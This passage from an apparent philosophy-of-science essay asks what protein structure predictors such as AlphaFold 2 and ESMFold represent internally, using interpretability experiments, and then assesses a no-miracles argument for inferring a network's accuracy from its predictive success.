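AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence and the sequences of related proteins, which it finds in databases. It lines these up so that matching positions share a column, forming a table called a multiple sequence alignment. *Starting at Go* (2023) explains that the alignment is useful because residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, even if they are far apart along the chain. For example, if a small residue mutates into a large one, the protein may keep its shape only if the residue it touches becomes smaller.

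The alignment goes into the Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks that maintains two sets of activations. The alignment representation has an entry for each residue of each sequence. Its first row, which corresponds to the protein itself, later becomes the "single" representation. The pair representation has an entry for every pair of residues, so a protein with 100 residues has 10,000 entries. Each block passes information between the two representations in both directions.

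The designers arranged some of the pair updates in triangles. If residues A and B are 5 ångströms apart and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. Each block therefore updates the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, for every possible B. Kieval cites this design as an example of building in knowledge of the target. It makes the rule about distances easier to learn but doesn't enforce it.

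The structure module then produces the shape. It starts with every residue at the same point, facing the same way, then moves and turns each one over several steps. The whole network then runs again with its own output as an extra input.

The main training error compares this shape with the measured one. The program lines the two up on one residue at a time, measures how far each atom is from its correct position, and limits how much any single atom can add to the error. A second error uses the final pair representation. A linear layer turns each entry into probabilities for a set of distance intervals, and the error is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct interval. The error is 0.22 if p is 0.8 and 2.3 if p is 0.1. The network also learns to fill in residues that are hidden in the alignment during training.

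| Quantity | How the designers treated it |
|---|---|
| Positions of atoms | Main training error |
| Distances between residues | Separate training error |
| Hidden residues in the alignment | Separate training error |
| Accuracy of each part of the predicted shape | Separate training error |
| Agreement among three distances | Encouraged by the triangular updates |
| Charge, energy, order of folding | Left open |

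Jumper and colleagues mention that the network builds hydrogen bonds well, although no part of the program scores them. Hydrogen bonds are weak attractions that help hold the chain in shape. The output therefore includes some features that the designers didn't specify, but it is harder to tell whether the network computes any of them as a sub-task.

### Atom positions

The atom positions are the least disputed candidate because they are the network's output and developers trained it on measured positions. But whether a prediction is correct can still depend on which shape we take as the target. Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold as producing the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. Some proteins fold only around a haem group, an iron-containing molecule. AlphaFold can predict the folded shape of such a protein even though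 its input doesn't include the haem. That prediction matches the structure in the archive but is wrong for the chain alone, which would not fold.

KaiB and α-synuclein are harder cases. KaiB, part of the daily clock in some bacteria, switches between two folds, but AlphaFold 2 consistently predicts the same one. α-Synuclein, a protein implicated in Parkinson's disease, has no stable shape, so there is no single correct structure to compare predictions with. Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, ran the five separately trained versions of AlphaFold 2 on it. One predicted an extended chain that was 45 per cent helix, and another predicted a more compact chain with no helix. At best, each could be right about a shape that the protein sometimes takes.

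Jumper and colleagues also looked for atom positions inside the network. They kept the network's weights fixed and trained a new structure module to read a shape from each of the 48 blocks. Over four passes through the network, this gave 192 intermediate shapes for each protein. For the protein LmrP, the final shape appeared within the first few layers. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, large parts of the shape kept changing until nearly the end.

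"Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold" describes each intermediate shape as the network's belief at that block. But the structure module used to produce the shape is a powerful probe and may have done much of the folding itself, just as a nonlinear probe can compute exclusive-or itself. Comparing blocks is more informative. The same kind of probe found a good shape for ORF8 only in late blocks, so the earlier blocks must have made the shape easier to read. Even so, the Evoformer may not contain atom positions, because the probe could have computed them from distances.

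### Moving a hairpin from one protein to another

In *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold* (2026), Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues changed the model's intermediate activations to find out what they do. ESMFold, a predictor from Meta, takes a single sequence instead of an alignment. A language model trained on 250 million protein sequences converts the sequence into activations, and then a "folding trunk" of 48 blocks updates a sequence representation and a pair representation, much as the Evoformer does. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026), an expanded version of the paper, repeats the experiments on OpenFold, a faithful reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, and on Boltz-1, whose design follows the later AlphaFold 3.

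The experiments use two common structures. In an alpha helix, the chain winds into a spiral. In a beta hairpin, two straighter stretches run side by side in opposite directions, joined by a tight turn. The researchers ran the network on a "donor" protein with a hairpin and recorded the activations for that region. Then they ran it on a "target" protein with two helices joined by a turn, and pasted the donor's activations over the target's for 15 to 20 residues. They also tried the reverse, pasting activations from helices into hairpins.

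This is an interchange intervention, like the ones on the hierarchical equality task. When the researchers replaced both representations in all 48 blocks, the donor's structure appeared in about 40 per cent of roughly 10,000 attempts. They then repeated the roughly 4,000 successful attempts, replacing only one representation in one block.

| What they replaced in ESMFold | Blocks where it worked | Best success rate |
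|---|---|---|
| Sequence representation | 0 to 7 | about 40%, at block 0 |
| Pair representation | from about 25 | about 22%, near block 35 |

These rates leave out the 60 per cent of attempts that had already failed. If a single-block replacement would have failed in those cases too, the best rates over all attempts would be about 16 and 9 per cent.

The sequence representation seems to stop mattering after the first few blocks because its information has moved into the pair representation. To check this, Lu and colleagues measured how far the pair representation moved towards the donor's after they replaced the sequence representation at block 0:

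s = ⟨z − z_target, z_donor − z_target⟩ / |z_donor − z_target|²

Here z is the pair representation after the replacement, and z_target and z_donor are the pair representations from normal runs. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The value of s is 0 if z hasn't changed and 1 if it has become the donor's.

The value of s rose quickly over about ten blocks and then changed slowly. When the researchers blocked the path from the sequence representation to the pair representation during those blocks, s didn't rise. Disabling that path early also eliminated almost all hairpins, while disabling the path in the other direction had little effect. OpenFold gave similar results. In Boltz-1, the transfer happened in the first four blocks, the only blocks where its design allows it.

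This is strong evidence about the route the information takes, but it doesn't show what the information is about. In ESMFold, a pasted sequence representation could carry the charges of the donor's residues, but could also carry the language model's own signal that this stretch is a hairpin.

### Distances and contacts

Lu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the distance between two residues from their entry in the pair representation. In late blocks, the probes explained about 90 per cent of the variation in distance in all three networks. This is unsurprising for AlphaFold 2's design, because its developers trained a linear layer to predict distances from the last block. The probes' accuracy does not show whether the rest of the network uses these distances, which is a more interesting question.

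The probe estimates the distance between two residues as d = w·z + b, where z is the pair's entry and w is a list of weights. Subtracting a multiple of w from z should therefore make the network treat the residues as closer. In proteins with two helices, the researchers did this to pairs of residues that would face each other in a hairpin, aiming for a distance of 5.5 ångströms. Hairpins formed in all three networks, mostly after changes to the middle and late blocks. In the first version of the study, which counted hydrogen bonds in ESMFold, the rate of hairpin formation peaked at around 40 per cent for changes in blocks 20 to 35.

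They also multiplied the whole pair representation by a number between 0 and 2 just before the structure module. Larger numbers made the predicted protein expand and smaller ones made it shrink. Over the full range, the average distance between residues changed by about 15 ångströms in ESMFold, 20 in OpenFold and 13 in Boltz-1. Doing the same to the sequence representation had no detectable effect.

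These results give a reason to choose distance as the target whether or not the network is accurate. The structure module uses these entries to set how far apart it places residues, so an error in an entry produces a corresponding error in the shape. Separation along the chain is a much worse candidate. The distance probes do poorly at the start, when the pair representation contains little except positions along the chain. Steering also moves residues closer in space without changing their places in the chain.

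The network might instead represent only contacts, meaning whether two residues lie within about 8 ångströms of each other. One part of it uses the pair representation in roughly this way. The entries affect how much one residue's sequence representation draws on another's, and in late blocks this effect separates contacts from other pairs almost perfectly in ESMFold and fairly well in the other two networks. When Lu and colleagues replaced the pair representation at block 27, attention to the donor's contacts rose by up to 400 per cent. But removing this effect reduced the number of hairpins only slightly, so the direct route to the structure module, which responds to degrees of distance and not just to contact, seems to matter more.

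If distance is the target, we can also ask whether the distances are accurate. AlphaFold 2's small errors on new proteins suggest that they usually are, since the structure module relies on the pair representation to build the shape. A direct check would compare the distances from the linear layer with measured distances for each protein.

### Charge

Lysine and arginine residues are positively charged, and aspartate and glutamate residues are negatively charged. Opposite charges attract, and pairs of oppositely charged residues often help hold the two sides of a hairpin together. A network could use this attraction, but the designers of these predictors didn't train them to.

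Lu and colleagues looked for charge by subtracting the average sequence representation of negative residues from that of positive residues, counting histidine as positive. The resulting direction separates the two groups almost perfectly within the first few blocks of each network. On its own, this shows very little, because the input already lists each residue's type, and the charge can be looked up from the type.

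The steering experiments are better evidence. In about 500 cases per network, the researchers took a region with two helices and pushed one towards "positive" and the other towards "negative". Hairpins formed in all three networks, mainly when the researchers steered early blocks. When they pushed both sides of existing hairpins towards the same charge, the sides moved apart by about 10 ångströms on average in ESMFold. With small proteins, once the push passed a threshold, the movement grew smoothly with the strength of the push and then levelled off.

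A direction found by subtracting averages contains every average difference between the two groups, not just charge. For example, lysine and arginine also have longer side chains than aspartate and glutamate. Pushing both sides the same way along this direction separated them, whichever way they were pushed, as expected if the network treated the direction as charge. If it treated the direction as size, pushing both one way should have separated them, and pushing both the other way should have brought them closer.

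This test has a weakness, though, because it used equal charges only on hairpins and opposite charges only on helices. Almost any disturbance might force the two sides of a hairpin apart, because they start out touching. Trying both kinds of charge on the same proteins would settle this. I find it harder to see how a general disturbance could turn helices into hairpins, so I think charge is still the best interpretation.

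But using charge doesn't require representing electrical forces. In measured structures, positive residues often sit beside negative ones. A network that had learned only this pattern would also bring opposite charges together and keep like charges apart. A network that calculated the force would need to make it weaken correctly with distance, and nobody has tested for that here. As with the orbit networks, a proxy for the force could be enough to produce this behavior.

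A histidine can gain or lose its charge as the acidity of its surroundings changes, and the flu virus relies on changes like this when it enters a cell. Standard predictors don't take acidity as an input, so their charge signal can match the usual charge of a type of residue, but not the charge of a particular histidine at a given acidity. Lu and colleagues suggest steering the signal by hand to explore such cases.

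### How much of this applies to AlphaFold 2

OpenFold shares AlphaFold 2's design, takes an alignment as input, and has the same two stages as ESMFold. Charge steering had a larger effect on it than on the other two networks. So the results probably apply to AlphaFold 2 too, at least for small structures like hairpins and helices. Lu and colleagues haven't tested larger ones, such as many-stranded sheets or contacts between distant parts of a protein. They also switched off the repeated passes through the network, which make little difference for short proteins but more for long ones.

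Many of the altered shapes are not realistic proteins. The networks gave them low confidence, some had broken chains or overlapping atoms, and the researchers couldn't find sequences that would fold into them. An intervention can still reveal how a part works when the result is unrealistic. This was true in Othello, where the network's answers were almost exactly right even for boards that no legal game could reach. But for the altered protein shapes, there is often no right answer to compare with.

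The three networks also encode pairs of residues similarly. Lu and colleagues rotated and rescaled OpenFold's pair representation to fit ESMFold's, then pasted it into ESMFold. Hairpins formed in up to about 15 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for ESMFold's own activations and 10 per cent for Boltz-1's. The match disappeared when they shuffled the pairs, so the fitting procedure didn't create it. The similarity makes it less likely that the results depend on a quirk of one network, but it doesn't help us choose between targets, because networks that learn from the same archive of structures could all learn the same proxy.

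### Energy and the laws of folding

A protein usually settles into a shape with low energy, much as a ball settles at the bottom of a valley. An energy function assigns an energy to every possible shape. A physicist would search for the shape with the lowest energy, which is very difficult because a protein chain has so many possible shapes.

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argued that AlphaFold 2 had learned an energy function. They proposed that the network uses the alignment to find roughly which valley of that function to search, and can judge shapes within the valley without further help. To test this, they gave AlphaFold 2 correct and incorrect candidate shapes without any related sequences, and ranked the candidates by its confidence. The ranking matched the candidates' real quality well enough that they called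 the method state of the art.

This was a good experiment because it removed the evolutionary evidence, so the network couldn't have been reading contacts from an alignment. But ranking shapes correctly requires much less than knowing their energies. In physics, the energies E₁ and E₂ of two shapes also determine how common each one is:

p₁/p₂ = exp((E₂ − E₁)/kT)

where T is temperature and k is a constant. At room temperature, a difference of 1.4 kilocalories per mole makes the lower-energy shape about ten times as common. Suppose three shapes have energies of 0, 1.4 and 2.8. For every hundred molecules with the first shape, about ten have the second and one has the third. A network that scored them 90, 89 and 20 would rank them perfectly and still be badly wrong about the energies. A score for "looks like something in the Protein Data Bank" could also produce the right ranking.

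*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) found that AlphaFold's scores correlated with measurements of how tightly various proteins bind to the protein LC8. The paper takes this as evidence that AlphaFold has learned an energy function, but adds that the function is unlikely to resemble the natural one except near its lowest points. The learned function would therefore be useful for recognising a good shape but unreliable for anything about how the protein reaches that shape.

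Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3, which predict the structure of a protein together with a molecule that binds to it, would allow a more direct test of whether predictors use physics. Researchers could change the residues around a binding site so that it should no longer hold its usual molecule, for instance by replacing them with glycine, which has almost no side chain. A model that calculated the attractions between the protein and the molecule should then change its prediction. If it still put the molecule in the same place, it would more likely have learned where such molecules usually go. AlphaFold 2 doesn't place small molecules, so either result would be only indirect evidence about it.

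Mehta weakened AlphaFold 2's weights to see how its predictions degraded. In the main experiment, he multiplied the weights in the first few Evoformer blocks by 0.75 and smoothed them slightly, then repeated this with more and more blocks. He also used smaller alignments than usual so the network would depend more on its weights.

For ubiquitin, a small, well-studied protein, the error stayed below 0.9 ångströms when Mehta weakened between 4 and 20 blocks. It rose to 3.9 ångströms at 30 blocks and 23 at 34. He divided the protein's contacts into three groups and recorded which group the predictions lost first. In 84 of 192 settings, the damage was strong enough to compare all three. The predictions lost the group that experiments had found least stable first in all 84. The core of the fold lasted longer than both other groups in 67 and tied with one of them in the other 17.

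The residues whose predicted positions varied most also moved most in physical simulations, with a correlation of up to 0.89. Much of this is because surface loops move more than the packed interior, but the correlation was still up to 0.79 after Mehta allowed for how deeply each residue is buried. The predictions varied about 18 times less than the simulated protein. Random changes of the same size to the weights mostly produced broken chains.

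Mehta suggests that these patterns arose because training made the network encode the most important contacts in a fold more robustly than the rest. But the network could show the same patterns without representing energy. The flexible parts of a protein vary most in position between measured structures, so the network might lose them first merely because it was less certain about them. The comparison with random changes doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because shrinking every weight in proportion is much gentler than changing the weights at random.

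Some of the results also look nothing like physics. The predicted shape collapsed when Mehta weakened three blocks, but not when he weakened two or four, and it partly recovered when he weakened nearly all 48. He says that the contacts were lost in an order that matches their stability, not the order in which ubiquitin folds, and that he can't rule out that the results come from the network failing smoothly or from its design. Weakening the weights also produces a different network, as further training did with the orbit network. To find an energy in the original network, somebody would have to identify the activations that carry it and show that later layers use them to choose between shapes.

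### Evolutionary statistics and remembered structures

AlphaFold 2 depends on evolutionary evidence. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy falls substantially when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 sequences, while going beyond about 100 helps only a little. *Adapting Co-Folding Models for Structure-Based Protein-Protein Docking Through Flow Matching* (2025) says that newer models also infer contacts mainly from such evidence. So the pair representation may record which positions change together, rather than the distances this usually indicates.

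Groups of identical proteins help separate these possibilities. Residues that touch across two copies of a protein also tend to change together, although they may be far apart within each copy. A network that treated such pairs as close within one copy would fold the chain wrongly. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold often predicts these proteins accurately, even when the copies are intertwined. It correctly predicted the structure of one protein that forms a group of three, although the input didn't give the number of copies and included only a weak match to a known structure. This suggests that the network does more than copy the statistics. The steering experiments also support the view that the late blocks represent distance.

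Evolutionary statistics are a better candidate for what the alignment representation encodes, because the designers trained it to fill in hidden residues. Its accuracy on that task is easy to define. When the network gives hidden residues an 80 per cent chance of being lysine, about 80 per cent of them should be lysine. But that would be accuracy about a family of sequences rather than about a protein's shape.

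The network might also reproduce structures memorized from its training data. Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold on 3,144 protein chains published after its training cutoff, excluding any with a close relative in the training data. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, so memorizing whole proteins can't explain most of its success, though it could still be combining memorized pieces.

KaiB provides better evidence of memorization. Mehta made 71,775 predictions for it with weakened weights, using all five versions of AlphaFold 2. The predicted shape fell apart but never changed into KaiB's other fold. This fits the conclusion of Chakravarty and Porter, whom he cites, that AlphaFold 2 relies on memorized structures and not evolutionary evidence when it predicts proteins that switch folds. However, Mehta tried only three settings, and a different kind of disturbance might have revealed the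 second fold.

*bish-bash-fold* (2026) offers a way to separate these sources of information. It splits the activations of AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 into features and sorts them by how they change when the alignment or the sequence is missing. Some features need the alignment, some are active only without it, some follow the sequence, and some seem to reflect a prior that doesn't depend on the input. AlphaFold 3 was less sensitive to poor inputs than Boltz-2. Probes on these features were also better than the usual confidence score at predicting whether newly designed proteins would work in the laboratory.

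Knowing which input a feature depends on is useful, but it isn't enough to determine what the feature represents. A feature that depends on the alignment could still represent distance. The study's categories also may not apply to the Evoformer, because the study examined the part of these models that replaced AlphaFold 2's structure module.

If AlphaFold 2 has memorised that two residues are 6 ångströms apart, its target is still the distance between them. In the same way, a driver who has memorised the way to the station and one who works it out from a map can both be right about where the station is. Memorisation does affect how far we should expect the accuracy to extend. A network that relies on it will probably do worse on proteins unlike those in its training data, or on a protein's second shape when the training data included only the first.

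### A verdict on each candidate

| Candidate | Can we call the network accurate about it? | What the accuracy would be about |
|---|---|---|
| Atom positions | Yes, for most proteins with one stable shape | The shape as it would appear in the Protein Data Bank |
| Distances between residues | Yes, with good but indirect evidence | Distances within that shape |
| Charge | Yes, but this is easy to get right | The usual charge of each type of residue |
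| Energy | Only as a ranking | Which candidate shapes are closer to the measured one |
| Laws or order of folding | No | No suitable activations identified so far |
| Evolutionary statistics | Probably, in the alignment representation | Which residues occur at each position in related proteins |
| Remembered structures | The question doesn't apply | A way of finding a shape, not a separate target |

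The first two conclusions would hold even if AlphaFold 2 represented no physics. A biologist who wants to know whether two residues touch can rely on the predicted distance, within the range of proteins where the network has done well. If she wants to know how strongly the residues attract each other, or what would happen if she replaced one of them, that success is much weaker evidence, because it was in predicting structure rather than forces or the effects of substitutions.

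## Whether accuracy can be ascribed before the target is known

Researchers needed thousands of interventions to learn even roughly what three protein predictors represent, and scientists rely on many networks that nobody has studied so closely. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom and his co-authors argue that we can sometimes call the representations in such a network accurate anyway. They accept that a system may carry out several sub-tasks and that it isn't always obvious what it has learned to represent. For example, they think it fairly uncontroversial that AlphaFold 2 represents the positions of the heavier atoms. They don't claim to know what it represents at lower levels while it refines those positions, but they suggest it may use many statistical laws about how parts of a structure fit together. They still hold that we can call these lower-level representations accurate overall without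 understanding the network any better than we do now.

Their evidence is the network's record of success. They adapt the no miracles argument, which philosophers have long used to support scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true. Rowbottom and his co-authors don't say whether the argument is sound, only that if it works for theories, it works for AI systems too. An opponent of realism who finds it absurd to infer a network's accuracy from its success could take that as a reason to doubt the original argument as well.

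### Success and base rates

In its simplest form, the no miracles argument concerns a single theory:

1. If the theory is approximately true, it will probably succeed.
2. If the theory isn't approximately true, it probably won't succeed.
3. So if the theory succeeds, it is probably approximately true.

This reasoning is an example of the *base rate fallacy*, because its premises leave out how common true theories are. Suppose, for example, that a medical test is positive for 90 per cent of people who have a disease and for 10 per cent of people who don't. If 10 people in a town of 10,000 have the disease, the test will be positive for 9 of them and for 999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has less than a 1 per cent chance of having the disease.

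A defender of the argument would be assuming what she set out to prove if she added that a fair share of theories are approximately true, because critics of realism deny this.

In 2018, Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann worked out a newer version of the argument, which estimates the base rate from the overall frequency of success. A doctor could do the same in the town by testing everyone. If only 10 people were ill, about 10 per cent of the results would be positive, and nearly all of those would be false alarms. If 30 per cent were positive, false alarms couldn't account for them all, so many more people would have to be ill.

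Let h be the chance of a positive result for someone who is ill, l the chance for someone who is healthy, and f the share of all results that are positive. The share of people who are ill, b, then has to satisfy

f = hb + l(1 − b), so b = (f − l)/(h − l)

With h = 0.9, l = 0.1 and f = 0.3, the doctor can calculate how common the disease is instead of guessing, since b is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The chance that someone with a positive result is ill is hb/f, which is 0.225/0.3, or 0.75.

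### The version for AI systems

Rowbottom and his co-authors replace being ill with being accurate, and testing positive with making successful predictions. A system counts as accurate if it accurately represents the things in the world that are relevant to its task. Their argument, for any predictive AI system that scientists use, is:

1. P(success | accurate) is high.
2. P(success | not accurate) is low.
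3. So P(accurate | success) is high.

All three probabilities take into account how often such systems succeed. The argument concerns accuracy instead of truth because a network contains no sentences but, like a map, can still be accurate. The argument also covers everything the system uses to get from input to output, not only the parts that resemble a theory.

The reliability of the conclusion depends on the numbers behind the two premises. Rowbottom and his co-authors illustrate the frequency version with the figures from the medical example, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, which give a successful theory a 75 per cent chance of being approximately true. They find it striking that the inference works even though only 30 per cent of theories succeed. The next table shows the results for 1,000 imaginary AI systems, first with the same figures and then with the chance of success without accuracy raised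 from 0.1 to 0.25.

| | Chance of success without accuracy: 0.1 | Chance of success without accuracy: 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate systems | 250 (base rate 0.25) | 77 (base rate about 0.08) |
| Accurate and successful | 225 | 69 |
| Inaccurate and successful | 75 | 231 |
| Chance that a successful system is accurate | 0.75 | about 0.23 |

A chance of 0.25 still sounds fairly low, but the conclusion is now probably false. Rearranging the formula shows why:

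P(accurate | success) = [h/(h − l)] × (1 − l/f)

The most important quantity is l/f, the chance of success without accuracy divided by the overall success rate. Even if inaccurate systems succeed just 2 per cent of the time, a successful system has only about a 20 per cent chance of being accurate if 2.5 per cent of all systems succeed.

The figures also have to describe the same collection of systems. Suppose laboratories discard 80 per cent of the 700 failures in the first column without reporting them. Of the 440 systems left, 300 are successful, so the success rate appears to be 68 per cent. The 300 successful systems have not changed, and 225 of them are accurate, so a successful system still has a 75 per cent chance of being accurate. Combining the 68 per cent rate with the original 0.9 and 0.1 would wrongly put that chance at 96 per cent.

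In medicine, researchers can measure the rate of false alarms by testing people they know to be healthy, but nobody has a large collection of networks known to be inaccurate. Rowbottom and his co-authors don't estimate the probabilities for AI systems, but they think it natural to suppose that many cases fit the premises. If AlphaFold 2 systematically misrepresented proteins, perhaps by breaking geometrical rules, it would be much less likely to predict their shapes. That is plausible for geometry but less so for energy, since a network could misrepresent the energies of shapes quite badly and still rank the shapes correctly.

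Training explains how we came to have a successful network, but the argument is supposed to explain why this network, as it now is, succeeds. Rowbottom and his co-authors use this distinction to answer the objection that training makes the argument unnecessary, since a network adjusted to predict well will naturally do so. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Jarrett Leplin: strict qualifying rules explain why the Wimbledon finalists are all great players, but not what makes a particular finalist great. The distinction seems right, but training could still greatly increase the success rate of inaccurate networks, because it rewards good predictions however the network makes them.

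Researchers could measure that rate in cases where they can check what a system has learned. Rowbottom and his co-authors apply their argument to decision trees as well as networks, and people can read a small decision tree's rules directly. Simulated worlds, such as those in the orbit experiments, would also help because every quantity in them is known. Researchers could train many systems, count those that succeed, and use interventions to see which of these represent the expected quantities. The results might not carry over to large networks, but they would be better than a guess.

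### Which targets the task involves

The argument requires us to know first what counts as relevant to a system's task. On the narrowest reading, only the output the system has to produce is relevant. AlphaFold 2 is then accurate if it gets the shapes of proteins right, which is also what it means for it to succeed. Success guarantees accuracy on this reading, but we learn nothing about the hidden layers from it. Kieval accepts that a network's predictions represent something definite and that scientists can use them to reason about the world, but he doesn't think this makes the network itself a scientific representation.

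On a wider reading, the relevant targets include the intermediate quantities that the system computes. This reading makes the conclusion interesting, but the second premise is no longer trivial, so we need a reason to believe that a network would rarely succeed if it got those quantities wrong.

Rowbottom and his co-authors could defend a position between the two. If a network predicts eclipses reliably, it must have something right about the Sun and the Moon, even if we can't tell whether it tracks their angles in the sky, their distances or a repeating cycle in the dates. We can believe that one of these is right without knowing which. That gives us more knowledge than the narrow reading does, but it doesn't tell us what else the network can do. A network that tracked positions might also predict the tides, while one that had learned only a cycle of dates wouldn't.

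Language models have an even wider range of possible targets. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that these models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct, and that they don't directly represent the world or the structure of natural languages. If he is right, a model's success at producing text is evidence that it is accurate about which text is appropriate. The model could be very accurate about that and still repeat a popular falsehood. Someone who assumed that the target was the world would draw a much stronger conclusion from the same success.

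### When a proxy would do

Proxies cast doubt on the premise that success is unlikely without accuracy. Babylonian astronomers could predict possible eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years, without knowing that the Moon orbits the Earth or that the Earth orbits the Sun. Similarly, a network could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits without calculating any forces. If such proxies are common, the probability of success without accuracy may be closer to 0.25 than to 0.1, or higher.

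A supporter of the argument can reply that the astronomers succeeded because the cycle is real. An orbit network that relies on ellipses is likewise accurate about ellipses. On this view, proxies show only that systems are often accurate about something other than what we expected, not that they often succeed without accuracy.

The reply is good, but it changes the conclusion. Suppose half the successful orbit networks represent force and half represent only ellipses. Then a successful network is certain to be accurate about one or the other, but has only a 50 per cent chance of being accurate about force. That certainty doesn't support a claim about force.

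We also have to say in advance which proxies count. Otherwise we could choose a target to fit any successful network, as with the stopped clock. A sensible restriction is to count a proxy only if the network uses it to produce its answers. The ellipse would count if changing the encoded ellipse changed the predicted path in the right way. But applying this restriction to a particular network requires researchers to look inside it, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

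### Familiar and new cases

A network's success on its training data is very weak evidence of accuracy. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which networks learned to reproduce random labels. The labels followed no rule, so the networks could only memorise them. Networks of the same design did well on new examples when they were trained on real labels. A perfect score on the training data is therefore compatible with a network having learned something general or having only memorised the labels.

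Rowbottom and his co-authors avoid this problem by considering only systems with many successful *novel* predictions. AlphaFold 2 is one such system. The structures it predicted at CASP14 were unpublished, so memorising could not have supplied complete answers.

But new cases can still resemble the training cases. The wolf classifier did well on new photographs as long as the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies didn't. If researchers draw the test cases from the same source as the training cases, any proxy that works in one set will probably work in the other. Success on new proteins with one stable shape is evidence that a system is accurate for proteins of that sort, but much weaker evidence that it is accurate for a protein like KaiB, which switches between two folds.

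We could run the argument separately for unusual cases, counting a system as successful only if it does well on those. The chance of success without accuracy should fall, since a proxy is less likely to keep working. But fewer systems would succeed overall, and the conclusion depends on the ratio of the chance of success without accuracy to the overall chance of success. Harder tests therefore help only if they eliminate a larger share of inaccurate systems than of accurate ones. Detours did this fairly well for the taxi networks, although they also caused errors in the network with the good map.

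### Whether the parts are accurate too

In 1846, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet should be, and observers then found Neptune. He relied on Newton's law of gravitation, the laws of mechanics, a simplified model of the solar system and a good deal of approximation. He also relied on the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern according to which a planet's distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's, is

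0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

For Uranus, n is 6 and the formula gives 19.6, close to the actual distance of 19.2. For the next planet it gives 38.8, but Neptune is at about 30.1. The law is false, but it contributed to the discovery of Neptune.

Rowbottom and his co-authors use this case to explain why their conclusion is about a system's machinery as a whole. If a successful prediction supported each assumption behind it separately, Neptune's discovery would support the Titius–Bode law. They claim instead that the representations behind successful predictions are fairly accurate taken together. They therefore accept the objection that an accurate whole can have inaccurate parts.

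They do apply the argument to one large part of AlphaFold 2, the Evoformer. If its representations were systematically inaccurate, they say, the predicted shapes would suffer. The argument is reasonable here because the Evoformer supplies nearly everything the later stages use. It is riskier for smaller parts, because errors can cancel. A navigator might believe that her ship has sailed for 10 hours at 11 knots when it has sailed for 11 hours at 10 knots. She is wrong about the time and the speed but right that it has covered 110 nautical miles. Nothing in training would push a network to correct a pair of errors that cancelled out on every training example.

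A more radical possibility is that the network has no meaningful parts that could be right or wrong. Duede agreed in 2023 that deep learning models represent their targets and concluded that we should understand them as highly idealized models. In the current version of his paper, he adds that we generally have no good reason to believe the models contain separate, local representations of parts of their targets, and he describes their capacity to represent as "largely global".

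We can cut out the piece of a printed photograph of a town that shows the church. If a computer compresses the photograph into a small file, the whole file still contains the picture, but there may be no part of the file that represents the church by itself. If networks are like the file, we can ask whether AlphaFold 2 is accurate about proteins, but not whether one of its layers is accurate about charge.

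Duede's view is compatible with ascribing overall accuracy, and may even make that the only kind we can ascribe. It fits badly with the suggestion that AlphaFold 2 has lower-level representations of its own whose subject we don't know. It also has to account for experiments in which researchers changed one square of Othello-GPT's board, one intersection in the taxi network and the distance between two residues in protein predictors, and each network mostly behaved as though only that thing had changed. These findings don't refute a claim about networks in general, because they come from tasks where researchers had a good idea of what to look for, and we should expect to find local representations more often in such tasks. But they show that we can't safely assume representations are global in a network nobody has examined.

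### Quasi-representations

Rowbottom and his co-authors once argued that AlphaFold 2's success has to do with its present state and not its training, because it would perform just as well if it had come into existence by chance, fully formed, on DeepMind's servers. They are right about its performance, but on the classical teleological theories of content, a system with no history, such as Swampman, represents nothing. If those theories are right, the accidental AlphaFold 2 would succeed without accurately representing anything, so success can't depend on representation in the full sense.

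The revised argument avoids this difficulty. The talk abstract *What’s hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?* introduces it as a response to two doubts about the earlier version. *Explaining AI’s successes* gives the full argument, replacing representations with quasi-representations, which are states that would be representations if they were about something.

Suppose the lichen on a boulder has, by chance, grown into the exact street plan of a nearby town. Nobody drew it and the town had no influence on it, so on most theories it isn't about the town. Still, a visitor could use a copy of the pattern to find the station. To be an accurate map of the town, the lichen lacks only a connection that makes it a map of that town. Similarly, the accidental AlphaFold 2 could contain accurate quasi-representations of distances, which would explain its success as well as real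 representations would.

The paper's main claim is that the new argument has whatever force traditional no-miracles reasoning has, and is more plausible than the version about representations because its conclusion is weaker. The paper adds that both selective realists and anti-realists could accept the new argument. Selective realists believe only in the parts of a theory that are responsible for its success, while anti-realists don't infer that a theory is true from its success. An anti-realist could agree that a network contains states that function like a map without agreeing that they are a map of anything.

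But the weaker conclusion doesn't change the arithmetic. We would still need to know how often networks succeed without accurate quasi-representations of the relevant kind. The weaker conclusion also makes the question of targets harder in one way, because a quasi-representation isn't about anything and so can't be wrong about anything. We can say only that it would be accurate if it were about distances, and perhaps that it would be inaccurate if it were about forces.

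*Explaining AI's successes* defends the argument against two objections, that it is underspecified and that it is trivial. Triviality is a serious worry because many things could count as representations if we could interpret them freely. With a complicated enough key, the lichen on any boulder can be matched to the streets of any town. Sutter and colleagues similarly matched an algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights by allowing a flexible mapping.

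A good answer to this, at least for networks, is to require a fixed key that also fits how the later layers use the state. A network with random weights has many hidden states, but its later layers don't use them to produce good predictions, so those states don't explain any success. With this restriction, the claim that a successful network contains accurate quasi-representations is substantial and could be false. For example, a huge table of stored answers might succeed on familiar questions without any intermediate states worth describing this way.

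### GraphCast and the weather

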